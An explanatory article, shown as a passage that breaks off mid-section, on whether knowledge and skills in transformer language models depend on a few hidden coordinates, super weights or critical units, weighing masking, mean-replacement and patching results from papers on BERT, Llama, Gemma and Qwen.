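# Whether knowledge and task performance in transformers localise to a few dimensions

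## What does it mean for a task or a fact to sit in a few dimensions?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them. Each layer updates the list, and the model uses the final version to predict the next piece of text. During these updates, the model does arithmetic or retrieves facts, such as that the Colosseum is in Rome. Researchers who study localisation try to find out whether a skill or a fact depends on a small part of the network or on a great many parts at once.

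In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) held one number of the list at zero in every layer of Qwen-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and gave the model multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The unaltered model got 73.3% right. Zeroing the most damaging number for each subject lowered the average to 22.0%, no better than guessing among four options. When the hundredth most damaging number was zeroed instead, the model still scored 72.0%, so most of the thousands of numbers in the list can each be zeroed with little effect.

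Whether we can conclude that the model's knowledge sits in the few numbers that matter depends on how a transformer works, what exactly the experimenters switched off, and what "sits in" means.

### The parts of a transformer

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a lookup table gives each token a vector. This vector is the token's hidden state (many researchers call it the residual stream), and each number in it is a hidden dimension, or hidden coordinate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the design of the Llama models, which other open families such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow. Each layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Every block computes something from the hidden state *h* and adds the result back:

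*h*(new) = *h* + *F*(RMSNorm(*h*))

Because each block only adds to its input, a value that an early block writes into coordinate 500 stays there until a later block cancels it. Coordinate 500 is therefore the same slot at every depth, and switching it off throughout the model is meaningful.

RMSNorm, the normalisation step, divides the hidden state by its length and multiplies it by √*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates, so that every block receives an input of the same overall size. Changing one coordinate therefore rescales all the others. For example, normalisation turns the four-coordinate hidden state (100, 1, 1, 1) into roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). If the large value is set to zero before normalisation, each of the others becomes about 1.15, nearly sixty times bigger. A coordinate can thus affect every later computation even if its value is the same for every text.

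Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several attention heads. For each token, a head calculates a set of weights, summing to one, over that token and the ones before it. The head then outputs the weighted average of vectors it has computed from those tokens.

Feed-forward blocks work on each token separately, and their units are the neurons. A neuron in a Llama-style model has two input vectors, *g* and *u*, and one output vector, *w*. Given the normalised hidden state *x*, it computes a single number, its activation:

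*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The neuron then adds *a* times *w* to the block's output, so it detects a pattern in the hidden state and writes back a fixed vector in proportion to the match. A block typically has three or four times as many neurons as the hidden state has coordinates. After the last block, a final normalisation and matrix multiplication convert the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

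### Four things called a dimension or a neuron

Researchers use "dimension" and "neuron" for at least four different objects, and results about one do not carry over to another.

Roh and colleagues mask hidden coordinates. Every block in the model takes the hidden state as its input, so zeroing one coordinate at every layer interferes with every block. A feed-forward neuron belongs to one block in one layer, and masking it removes only one term from the sum that forms that block's output. He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, call these neurons "intermediate dimensions" and count 1.35 million of them in Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its feed-forward blocks into many small ones and runs only a few for each token. Twelve neurons out of 1.35 million are a much smaller part of a model than twelve hidden coordinates out of a few thousand.

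A single weight is an even smaller unit, such as the number that sets how strongly a given neuron writes to a given coordinate, yet it can be critical. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing the few so-called super weights of OLMo-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.59 to 42,024.

The last object is a direction: a weighted mixture of coordinates, such as 0.6 times coordinate 12 plus 0.8 times coordinate 907. A model could record something as simple as "this text is in French" along one direction that mixes a thousand coordinates. One number would then describe the property completely, and nobody would find it by inspecting coordinates one at a time. (Whether individual coordinates have any special standing, or are just one possible choice of axes, is the question of the privileged basis.)

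Papers use "neuron" in different ways. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama) uses it for values inside an attention block, just before the block's output matrix. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) refers to over 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model, which is hundreds of times the number of feed-forward neurons in a model of that size. From here on, "neuron" means a feed-forward neuron unless stated otherwise.

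### Local and distributed codes

The debate over whether networks store things in particular places is much older than transformers. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions most people still use. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

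Suppose a network has to represent eight animals: horse, Great Dane, elephant, tiger, rabbit, cat, vole and weasel. A local code uses eight units, one per animal, so switching off the horse unit removes only the horse. A distributed code needs only three units, which stand for "large", "domestic" and "plant-eating". The horse is then (1, 1, 1), the elephant (1, 0, 1), the rabbit (0, 1, 1) and the weasel (0, 0, 0). Hinton and colleagues describe such a code as picking out an item by the intersection of the sets that its active units stand for. Switching off "large" changes the horse's code to the rabbit's, the Great Dane's to the cat's, the elephant's to the vole's and the tiger's to the weasel's, but leaves the codes for the four small animals unchanged.

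The three-unit code uses fewer dimensions than the local one, but no animal has its own dimension. Being low-dimensional is therefore a different property from being localised.

Hinton and colleagues also argued that distributed codes are better when units are scarce. They considered units that each respond to a zone in a space of possible features, with the zones overlapping. If *n* units have zones of radius *r* in a *k*-dimensional space, the accuracy with which the active units together locate a feature is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the whole code 32 times more accurate, even though each unit becomes less precise. The scheme fails when many features are present close together, because each zone then contains several of them.

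In neuroscience, the local view is known as the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that encodes one's own grandmother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term to a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT, about a fictional surgeon who cured a patient of his troublesome mother by removing the cells that encoded her, and then moved on to grandmothers. Recordings from patients with implanted electrodes later made the idea more plausible. The best-known case is a cell that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. However, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the same cell also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, and *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* holds that such cells work in assemblies, with a group firing for each concept.

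Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, thinks critics have misrepresented the grandmother cell theory. In his version, single neurons code only for familiar categories. A neuron may respond weakly to similar things, and recognition happens when its activity passes a threshold. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, reply that nobody can show that a cell responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. They cite an estimate that a familiar item activates about two in every thousand cells of the medial temporal lobe, or two million cells, and that each cell may respond to 50 to 150 different objects.

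Two of Plaut and McClelland's distinctions apply directly to language models. A code is local only relative to a chosen set of entities. In the animal example, the unit for "large" is a local code for size and part of a distributed code for horses. Similarly, a coordinate could be local for "this is mathematics" and carry almost no information about any particular theorem. They also distinguish activity, the pattern that an input evokes, from knowledge, which lies in the connection weights that produce the pattern. Either can be local while the other is distributed, so finding a neuron that fires only for the Colosseum would not by itself show that the facts about the Colosseum lie in that neuron's weights.

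### What each intervention removes

The simplest way to find out what a part of a model does is to remove it. In a running model, this means replacing the part's activation with something else, and the choice of replacement matters a lot.

Masking, or zero ablation, sets the activation to zero, while mean replacement, or mean ablation, sets it to its average over a body of text. Suppose a coordinate always lies between 998 and 1,002. Mean replacement removes only the small variation, which is the only part that can differ between a question about Rome and one about Paris. Masking also removes the baseline of about 1,000. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean replacement slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning to the model. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise warns that zeroing can cause disruptions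 that never arise in normal use.

Pochinkov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of damage from any ablation: removing information and pushing the model into a state unlike those it normally passes through. When they replaced a random half of the attention values in Mistral 7B with zeros, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 48.0%. It fell to 49.7% with means, and to between 18% and 27% with values from random or unrelated text. Zeros and means gave similar results because most of these attention values centre on zero. The two replacements would differ greatly for a coordinate whose values are near a thousand.

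Activation patching replaces an activation with the model's activation on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites a chosen part with the saved values. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so anything that handles English, or locations in general, has much the same value in both runs, and patching it changes little. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would test for language instead. This makes patching much more precise than masking, but its results hold only for the contrast between the prompts that the experimenter picked.

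### Necessary, sufficient, selective, readable

"Arithmetic sits in these neurons" can mean four things, and each has its own test.

A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing the part makes the behaviour disappear. Under the strict definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. The usual test of sufficiency is weaker because the rest of the network stays active. The experimenter runs the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, patches in the part's activation from a run that had it, and checks whether the behaviour returns.

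Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, breaking either one breaks the output, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, breaking one has no effect, and restoring one brings the output back. Real models contain both arrangements. Qin and colleagues found four units in Llama-3.2-1B that are necessary as a group but not individually. Masking any one of them moved perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, while masking all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

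Selectivity is the degree to which removing part of a model harms one behaviour and spares others. Measured selectivity depends on which other behaviours the experimenter tests, and how. When He and colleagues masked twelve neurons, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 35.9% to 0.8%, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%. He and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the mathematics problems requiring several steps of coherent working and the knowledge tests only a single letter, so the result does not by itself show that the neurons form a mathematics module.

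Finally, a part carries readable information if someone can work out from its activation what the input was about, usually by training a small classifier called a probe. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, class this as evidence of association only. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but only an intervention can test whether the model uses it.

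An imaginary machine shows how much the four can differ. It does sums and names capital cities. It contains a power supply, an arithmetic chip, a memory for capitals, and a log that records every answer and connects to nothing else. A second version has two arithmetic chips, either of which can drive the display. An engineer tests the parts on the sum 2 + 3. To test whether a part is sufficient, she leaves the keypad blank and puts only that part into the state it had when someone typed the sum.

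| Part | Necessary for sums | Sufficient for sums | Selective for sums | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | yes | no | no | no |
| The only arithmetic chip | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One of two arithmetic chips | no | yes | no | yes |
| Internal log | no | no | no | yes |

An engineer who removed parts and tested only sums would get the same result for the power supply as for the arithmetic chip. She would also conclude that each of the deluxe chips was useless. Biology has mixed cases too. Plaut and McClelland point out that the retina is necessary for recognising an object by sight, and contains all the relevant information, but cannot recognise anything by itself.

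Even a positive test result should be stated carefully, because necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tried, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues. One reason for caution is an illusion that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. A direction can combine two components, one that varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and another that can affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching along this direction changes the answer as expected, but through a pathway the model was not using before.

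### The answers on offer

Researchers have proposed four main interpretations of the lopsided masking results. Some could be true together, since a model could use a few coordinates for some general processing and store its facts across neurons in many layers.

Roh and colleagues claim that a few coordinates contain specialised knowledge. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, they found one coordinate that is largest on numbers and mathematical operators, and another that is largest on terms like "ATP" and "phosphorylation". If they are right, masking a mathematics coordinate should reduce the model's performance on mathematics much more than on biology.

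Other researchers think the few critical parts are general machinery that the model needs for every task. Sun and colleagues study massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, and conclude that they act as "implicit parameters" because they stay nearly constant from one text to the next. Qin and colleagues reach a similar view of their critical units, because three models of 70 billion parameters or more scored zero on all seven benchmarks once those units were turned off. If they are right, disabling the critical parts should harm performance on all tasks, and a probe should find little in those parts that distinguishes one question from another.

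A third possibility is that knowledge is spread over many parts and some of it is duplicated. Removing one part would then have little effect on any particular fact, so ablation would understate that part's role. Researchers have seen later layers compensate for a missing attention layer, which they call the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that an ablation importance score is measured after the network has already compensated for part of the damage.

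A skill or fact may also be low-dimensional without lining up with individual coordinates. It might occupy a few directions, each a mixture of thousands of coordinates. Masking coordinates one by one would then be the wrong test, and removing the right direction should do more focused damage than masking any single coordinate.

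## What happens when a single dimension or neuron is switched off?

Deleting parts of a transformer often does little harm. Engineers trying to make models smaller had found that they could remove many of the weights and attention heads of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with little loss of accuracy. But Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) then reported in *BERT Busters* that the model performed much worse without two particular coordinates of its hidden state.

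### Two coordinates in BERT

BERT reads a whole text at once and fills in missing words, whereas models like Llama and Qwen continue a text from left to right. The hidden state of BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 768 coordinates and passes through 12 layers. Each layer ends with a normalisation step that rescales the hidden state, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, the bias.

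Kovaleva and colleagues searched for coordinates whose scaling factor and bias both lay at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. Only coordinates 308 and 381 qualified. Setting a coordinate's scaling factor and bias to zero in every layer makes that coordinate zero at the end of each layer. Doing this for both coordinates changes 48 of the roughly 110 million parameters.

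Disabling two outlier coordinates in BERT raised its loss on missing words from 2.30 to 4.53. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity rose from about 10 to about 93. Disabling two random coordinates instead gave an average loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, disabling the two outlier coordinates raised the loss even more, from 1.99 to 7.85. Given a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, the altered RoBERTa filled the gaps with nonsense and also garbled words that had not been hidden.

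Kovaleva and colleagues next fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on one task at a time, and disabled the coordinates either before or after that training. The table shows how many points the score changed on three of the tasks.

| Coordinates disabled | Rating how similar two sentences are | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|
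| 308, after fine-tuning | −23.4 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 381, after fine-tuning | −4.4 | −22.2 | −13.7 |
| Both, after fine-tuning | −44.1 | −32.3 | −27.9 |
| Random pair, after fine-tuning | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Both, before fine-tuning | −1.6 | −2.9 | −1.4 |

In the first two rows, coordinate 308 appears to support similarity and 381 grammar. But neither seems to be essential, because the last row shows that BERT came within three points of its normal score on every task when it learned the tasks with both coordinates already disabled. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so this result shows that other coordinates can replace these two, though the original model may still have relied on them. The outliers' positions are also accidental, since two published copies of BERT-base with the same design have them at different coordinates.

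The effect was much weaker in GPT-2, the only left-to-right model in the study. Disabling the coordinate with the largest effect raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six at once multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

### One weight in Llama-7B

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero, rather than a whole coordinate, and left the model's billions of other weights unchanged. This "super weight", in layer 2 of Llama-7B, sets how strongly neuron 7003 writes to hidden coordinate 3968. As a control, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than it.

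| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight zeroed, its large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Finding such a weight takes one run of the model on one prompt. The amount that a feed-forward block writes to coordinate *j* is a sum over its neurons, each contributing its activation *a* times a weight *w*:

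*y*(*j*) = Σ *a*(*k*) × *w*(*j*, *k*), summed over all neurons *k*

If an activation and the weight it is multiplied by are both very large, their product dominates the sum. Yu and colleagues therefore looked for a layer in which one neuron's activation and one output coordinate spike together. The indices of that neuron and coordinate identify the weight. They set it to zero and repeated the search until the largest activations had mostly disappeared. Most models had no more than three of these "super weights", and the most found in any model was six.

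The positions of the super weights connect Yu and colleagues' finding to the older one about coordinates. All four super weights in OLMo-7B write to hidden coordinate 269, and all three in Llama-30B write to coordinate 5633. In Llama-7B, the single super weight produces a huge value at coordinate 3968, which stays the same through all later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shrinks this value by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the huge value (last row of the table), the model regained about 42% of its lost accuracy, but perplexity stayed above 700. The huge value therefore accounts for only part of the weight's importance.

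Without the super weight, the model defaults to the most common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the weight removed, the top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold. The model has largely stopped using the context, which is a broader failure than losing particular facts.

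Some models have no such weak point, or none that is easy to find. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that zeroing the largest weights of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B was harmless.

### Testing every coordinate in turn

Researchers noticed BERT's outliers and Llama's super weight because they were unusually large. Roh and colleagues instead tested every coordinate of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, without first guessing which ones mattered. They drew 100 questions per subject from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, and split them in half. They used one half to measure how large each coordinate was, and the other to measure accuracy when one coordinate at a time was set to zero at every layer after the initial lookup table. They then ranked the coordinates within each subject by how much accuracy fell and averaged over the subjects.

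| Coordinate zeroed | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.53% | 73.30% |
| Most damaging | 41.97% | 21.97% |
| 2nd | 46.81% | 38.67% |
| 5th | 50.71% | 63.44% |
| 10th | 52.39% | 68.98% |
| 100th | 54.25% | 71.97% |

The ranking somewhat exaggerates the damage, because Roh and colleagues picked the worst coordinates using the same 50 questions that they report scores for. Each question is worth two points, and switching off almost any part of a model can change a borderline answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In Gemma-2-2B, an average of 38 coordinates per subject raised accuracy by two points or more when zeroed. Probably few of these coordinates actually harm the model's performance, and zeroing them just happened to correct a borderline answer. Similarly, zeroing the 100th most damaging coordinate lowers Gemma's accuracy by 2.28 points, about one question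 in 50, and some of the 2,304 coordinates would probably have an effect that large even if none of them mattered much.

A second ranking in the same paper avoids this problem. Roh and colleagues also ranked the coordinates by size, measured on the other half of the questions, and masked them in that order. Masking the largest coordinate lowered Gemma's score by 11.40 points, compared with 14.56 for the most damaging one. In Qwen, zeroing the second-largest coordinate left an accuracy of 23.39%. The collapse is therefore real, and selecting the most damaging coordinate adds only a few points to it.

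The size of Qwen's collapse is a reason to doubt that the missing coordinate held knowledge of the subject. A model that had lost only that knowledge would still pick one of the four letters and score about 25% by guessing. Over the experiment's 2,850 questions, the standard error on that figure is less than one point, so 21.97% is clearly below chance. Choosing the worst coordinate separately for each subject explains some of the shortfall. Another likely cause is that the damaged model sometimes failed to produce a letter. In a later experiment that starts from the same 73.30%, Roh and colleagues compared the generated text strictly with the right answer, so a reply that is not a letter scores zero.

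### Are the largest coordinates the important ones?

Masking thousands of coordinates one by one is slow, so Roh and colleagues proposed a shortcut that needs only the sizes. If *h* is the value of coordinate *j* at a given layer, question and token, its score is:

*s*(*j*) = average over layers and questions of | average over tokens of *h* |

They call the 100 coordinates with the highest scores for a subject its domain-critical dimensions. On average, this group contained 89.39% of the ten coordinates that did the most damage when masked. A random choice of 100 from Gemma's 2,304 would contain about 4% of them. Size is thus a very good guide to which coordinates a model needs, though it can do without most of the large ones. For example, masking the 100th largest lowered Gemma's performance by 0.60 points.

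Roh and colleagues go further and argue that these coordinates are large because they specialise in a subject. They base this on which tokens receive the highest values. Coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2B appears to mark the topic. On a question about cellular respiration, the tokens with high values include "biology", "Krebs" and "cellular", and on a probability question they include "mathematics" and "probability". They link coordinate 1046 to mathematical symbols and coordinate 2106 to biological terms.

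To check this on more than a few questions, they took the 100 highest-scoring tokens for each coordinate and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort them into classes. In the biology questions, 84% of the top tokens for coordinate 334 and 73% of those for coordinate 2106 were biological terms. In the mathematics questions, 53% of the top tokens for 334 were mathematical, while most of those for 2106 were general words. For coordinate 1046, 34% of the top tokens in the mathematics questions were numbers and 19% were variables, while general words were the largest class in the biology questions.

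These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of biological terms a randomly chosen coordinate would get. Biology questions are full of biological words, and GPT-4o-mini was instructed to prefer the subject's own classes whenever a token could fit one. Some of the labels also change with the questions. Roh and colleagues describe coordinate 987 as specialising in chemical substances, based on chemistry questions, but they also list it among the coordinates that are active more often in mathematics than in biology.

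A bigger difficulty is that coordinate 334 takes by far its largest value, 2,043.9 in the appendix, on the marker that opens every text. This value is identical in all the biology and mathematics questions shown, because a left-to-right model processes the first token without any information about what follows. It therefore carries no information about the subject. Roh and colleagues left this marker out of their count of token classes. On ordinary words the differences are modest. In a question about lipids, 334 has a value of 147.3 on "biology" and 115.7 on "about". Zeroing the coordinate removes both the readable information it carries about the topic and a large value that is present everywhere.

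Coordinate 535 is a more extreme case. Its value is 932.1 on the opening marker and at most about 15 on any other token in the questions shown. In a 100-token question, the marker alone adds more than nine to the coordinate's average, which is most of the average needed to rank among the ten largest for biology.

In a question about the area of a triangle, the highest value of coordinate 1046, the supposed number detector, is 0.4, on the digit 2, and its tenth highest is −6.3. Its large magnitude therefore comes from strongly negative values on ordinary words, and it is closest to zero on digits. These figures are averages over layers, but if they are representative, setting the coordinate to zero gives every word roughly the value that digits normally have, which is closer to switching a number detector on everywhere than to removing it.

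### Do different subjects depend on different coordinates?

The critical coordinates for biology and mathematics mostly overlap, whereas they should differ if they held specialised knowledge. Eight of the ten coordinates shown for high school biology also appear among the ten for high school mathematics, and the first four (334, 1393, 1645 and 1068) are the same and in the same order. Coordinate 334 also ranks first in chemistry and computer science. Roh and colleagues describe 1645 as following the multiple-choice format of the prompt ("Answer", "questions") and 1068 as responding to words like "the" and "of". A model might well need both to answer exam questions in any subject.

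Roh and colleagues tested whether the damage is specific to a subject. They masked the coordinate at a given position in the subject's own list and compared the result with masking the coordinate at the same position in another, randomly chosen subject's list.

| Position in the list | Points lost, own subject's coordinate | Points lost, other subject's coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 5.23 | 1.86 |
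| 5th | 3.37 | 1.89 |
| 10th | 3.37 | 1.75 |
| 15th | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| 20th | 1.09 | 0.21 |

This is the paper's best evidence for specialisation. A subject's own coordinates did more harm than other subjects' coordinates at all five positions, with gaps of 0.4 to 3.4 points. But the comparison begins at the third position, so it omits the coordinate that does the most damage. At least four subjects have 334 as their first coordinate, so swapping lists among them would have changed nothing at that position. Biology and mathematics also share their third coordinate, so the 3.4-point gap must come from subjects with a different order. Another table lists the 5.23-point loss under the second position, so one of the two labels is probably wrong. The results suggest a small subject-specific effect and a much larger effect shared across subjects.

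The appendix has no control that replaces the coordinate with its mean, so we can't tell from the masking results whether the model was missing the information about the topic or the coordinate's constant part.

### Steering with a few coordinates

Roh and colleagues also tried to improve the model's performance by changing the same coordinates. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden state while the model runs. For each subject, they subtracted the average hidden state on questions the model got wrong from the average on questions it got right. They then added a multiple of this difference, either to all the coordinates or only to the *k* largest.

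Steering all 2,304 coordinates of Gemma-2-2B raised accuracy by 1.51 points on average, while steering only the largest raised it by 3.09. Steering only the largest did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18. It also did better in four other models, by 0.95 to 1.93 points.

Most of the restricted version's advantage in Gemma may come from how Roh and colleagues chose the settings. For each subject, they report the best result on the evaluation questions, which gave the full version ten attempts (one per steering strength) and the restricted version fifty (ten strengths at each of five values of *k*). When they fixed *k* at 100 for all subjects, the gain was 1.47 points, slightly less than from steering all the coordinates. At 500 it was 2.07, about a quarter of a question per subject better than full steering. The exam experiment also lacks a comparison with 500 randomly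 chosen coordinates, so it shows that steering doesn't need all the coordinates, but not that the subject is represented in the largest ones.

### Three units in a model of 72 billion parameters

Qin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that a model needs to produce language at all. They first fed the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, then 100 copies of the passage with random noise added to the token vectors. They scored each unit's importance as the average absolute difference between its activation on the clean passage and on the noisy copies. They then masked the most important unit, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

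The search covered 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It stopped after 3 units in six of the models and after 45, the most for any model, in Qwen2.5-32B. Masking three units raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B, and from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B. The paper's abstract attributes this rise of 20 orders of magnitude to the 72-billion-parameter model, but it occurred in Gemma-7B. A model that spread its probability evenly over Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 256,000, so the damaged Gemma must have been confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

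Performance collapses abruptly when the last of a model's few critical units is masked. In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 74% with one critical unit masked, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with all three. Llama-3.2-3B behaved like the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Masking any three of its four critical units left perplexity at about 30 or lower, but masking all four raised it to 387,000. Qin and colleagues infer that the units work as a group and can compensate for one another. Testing one unit at a time, as Roh and colleagues did, would have missed all four units in Llama-3.2-3B.

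The critical units also seem to depend little on the text's topic. Qin and colleagues repeated the search in the DeepSeek model with 16 passages, including news, biographies and film descriptions, in five languages, and found the same three units every time. Masking the units found in one version of a model also ruined versions that had different later training.

It is less clear what these units are, because the paper never defines "neuron", and its count of 1.1 billion far exceeds the roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-72B. The published ratios would roughly fit a count of every intermediate value in every layer, taken separately at each of about 115 tokens. If this reconstruction is right, a "neuron" could be a single intermediate value at a single token.

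Most of the critical units are in the output of the down-projection, the matrix through which a feed-forward block writes to the hidden state, and they are mainly in the first and last layers. Masking one of these outputs stops the block from writing to one coordinate of the hidden state. Super weights are entries of the same matrix, a connection that Qin and colleagues note in their conference slides. Masking the output that a super weight feeds removes everything the super weight contributes.

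Feed-forward neurons in the usual sense were much less critical. As a control, Qin and colleagues masked outputs of the two matrices that compute a neuron's activation. Setting either matrix's output to zero silences the neuron. Masking the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs raised perplexity from 18 to 307 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B. Qin and colleagues call this mild, though both increases exceed their own tenfold threshold for collapse. Even so, masking four down-projection outputs had an effect hundreds or thousands of times larger.

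### Lost text and lost knowledge

After masking, the three largest models that Qin and colleagues tested scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which a loss of knowledge alone could not explain. Random guesses on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, would be right at least one time in ten, but Qin and colleagues accepted only replies in the exact form "The answer is (X)". Two of the other benchmarks barely measure correctness. The programming score is the share of replies that contain something recognisable as code, and the school mathematics score counts signs of step-by-step reasoning such as "first" and "therefore". Llama-3.3-70B answered every sample question with a row of backslashes, which fails all of these tests regardless of how much knowledge the model retains.

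The damage can look less severe when a model is scored on answer probabilities instead of the text it writes. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post for the company Ceramic AI, removed candidate super weights from several mixture-of-experts models. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text, producing strings of asterisks instead. Wesel then tested it on 570 MMLU questions by checking which of the letters A to D had the highest probability, and it still did better than guessing. This is a small test of a single model, but it suggests that some of the knowledge survived and still influenced the output.

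The damage from removing a single coordinate also varies between models of similar size. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in blanks rather than from left to right. One of its coordinates is up to five times larger than the next largest at every position in the text, and removing it reduced the model's output to repetitive loops. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the five largest coordinates are similar in size, and removing the largest lowered accuracy only slightly on a small set of mathematics problems.

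Qin and colleagues multiplied the seven critical units of Llama-3.3-70B by different factors and measured perplexity, which is normally 5.5. This may be their most revealing experiment, although they ran it only to justify their choice of masking.

| Factor applied to the critical units | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 (masking) | 3,850,230 |
| −1 (sign reversed) | 25.8 |
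| −5 | 189 |

Removing these units was about 150,000 times worse than reversing their signs. If the units recorded something about the text, reversal should be at least as harmful as removal, because the rest of the model would receive the opposite information. Instead, the model still works fairly well with the signs reversed, as long as the units stay large. Exam knowledge seems unlikely to be stored in that form. The masking experiments show that a handful of units can be necessary for almost everything a model does, but they don't show what those units contribute.

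## Why does switching off so few dimensions do so much damage?

Setting a value to zero removes both the part that varies with the text and the part that stays constant. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects by comparing what happened when they set values to zero with what happened when they replaced them with their averages. They found that the models depended on a few enormous values that hardly change from one text to the next.

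### Four values in LLaMA2-7B

They define a massive activation as a value above 100 that is also around 1,000 times the median size in the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B these values occur in only two hidden coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and on only two tokens: the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. Most texts therefore contain four of them. The largest is about 2,600, while a typical value is 0.2.

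Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the four values once, in the output of layer 2, where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. They did the same at layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B, which has only two massive activations, both on the first token. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tests of reading, common sense and school science.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
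|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on average across these tests, because three offer two possible answers and the other two usually offer four. Both models scored slightly below that when the values were set to zero. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm.

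The averages came from 100 unrelated texts, so a model running on them has the same four numbers whether the question is about magnets or cookery. It still answers as well as before, so the information it uses to tell one question from another must be somewhere else. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare the massive activations to the bias *b* in *y* = *Wx* + *b*, a constant that the model adds whatever the input.

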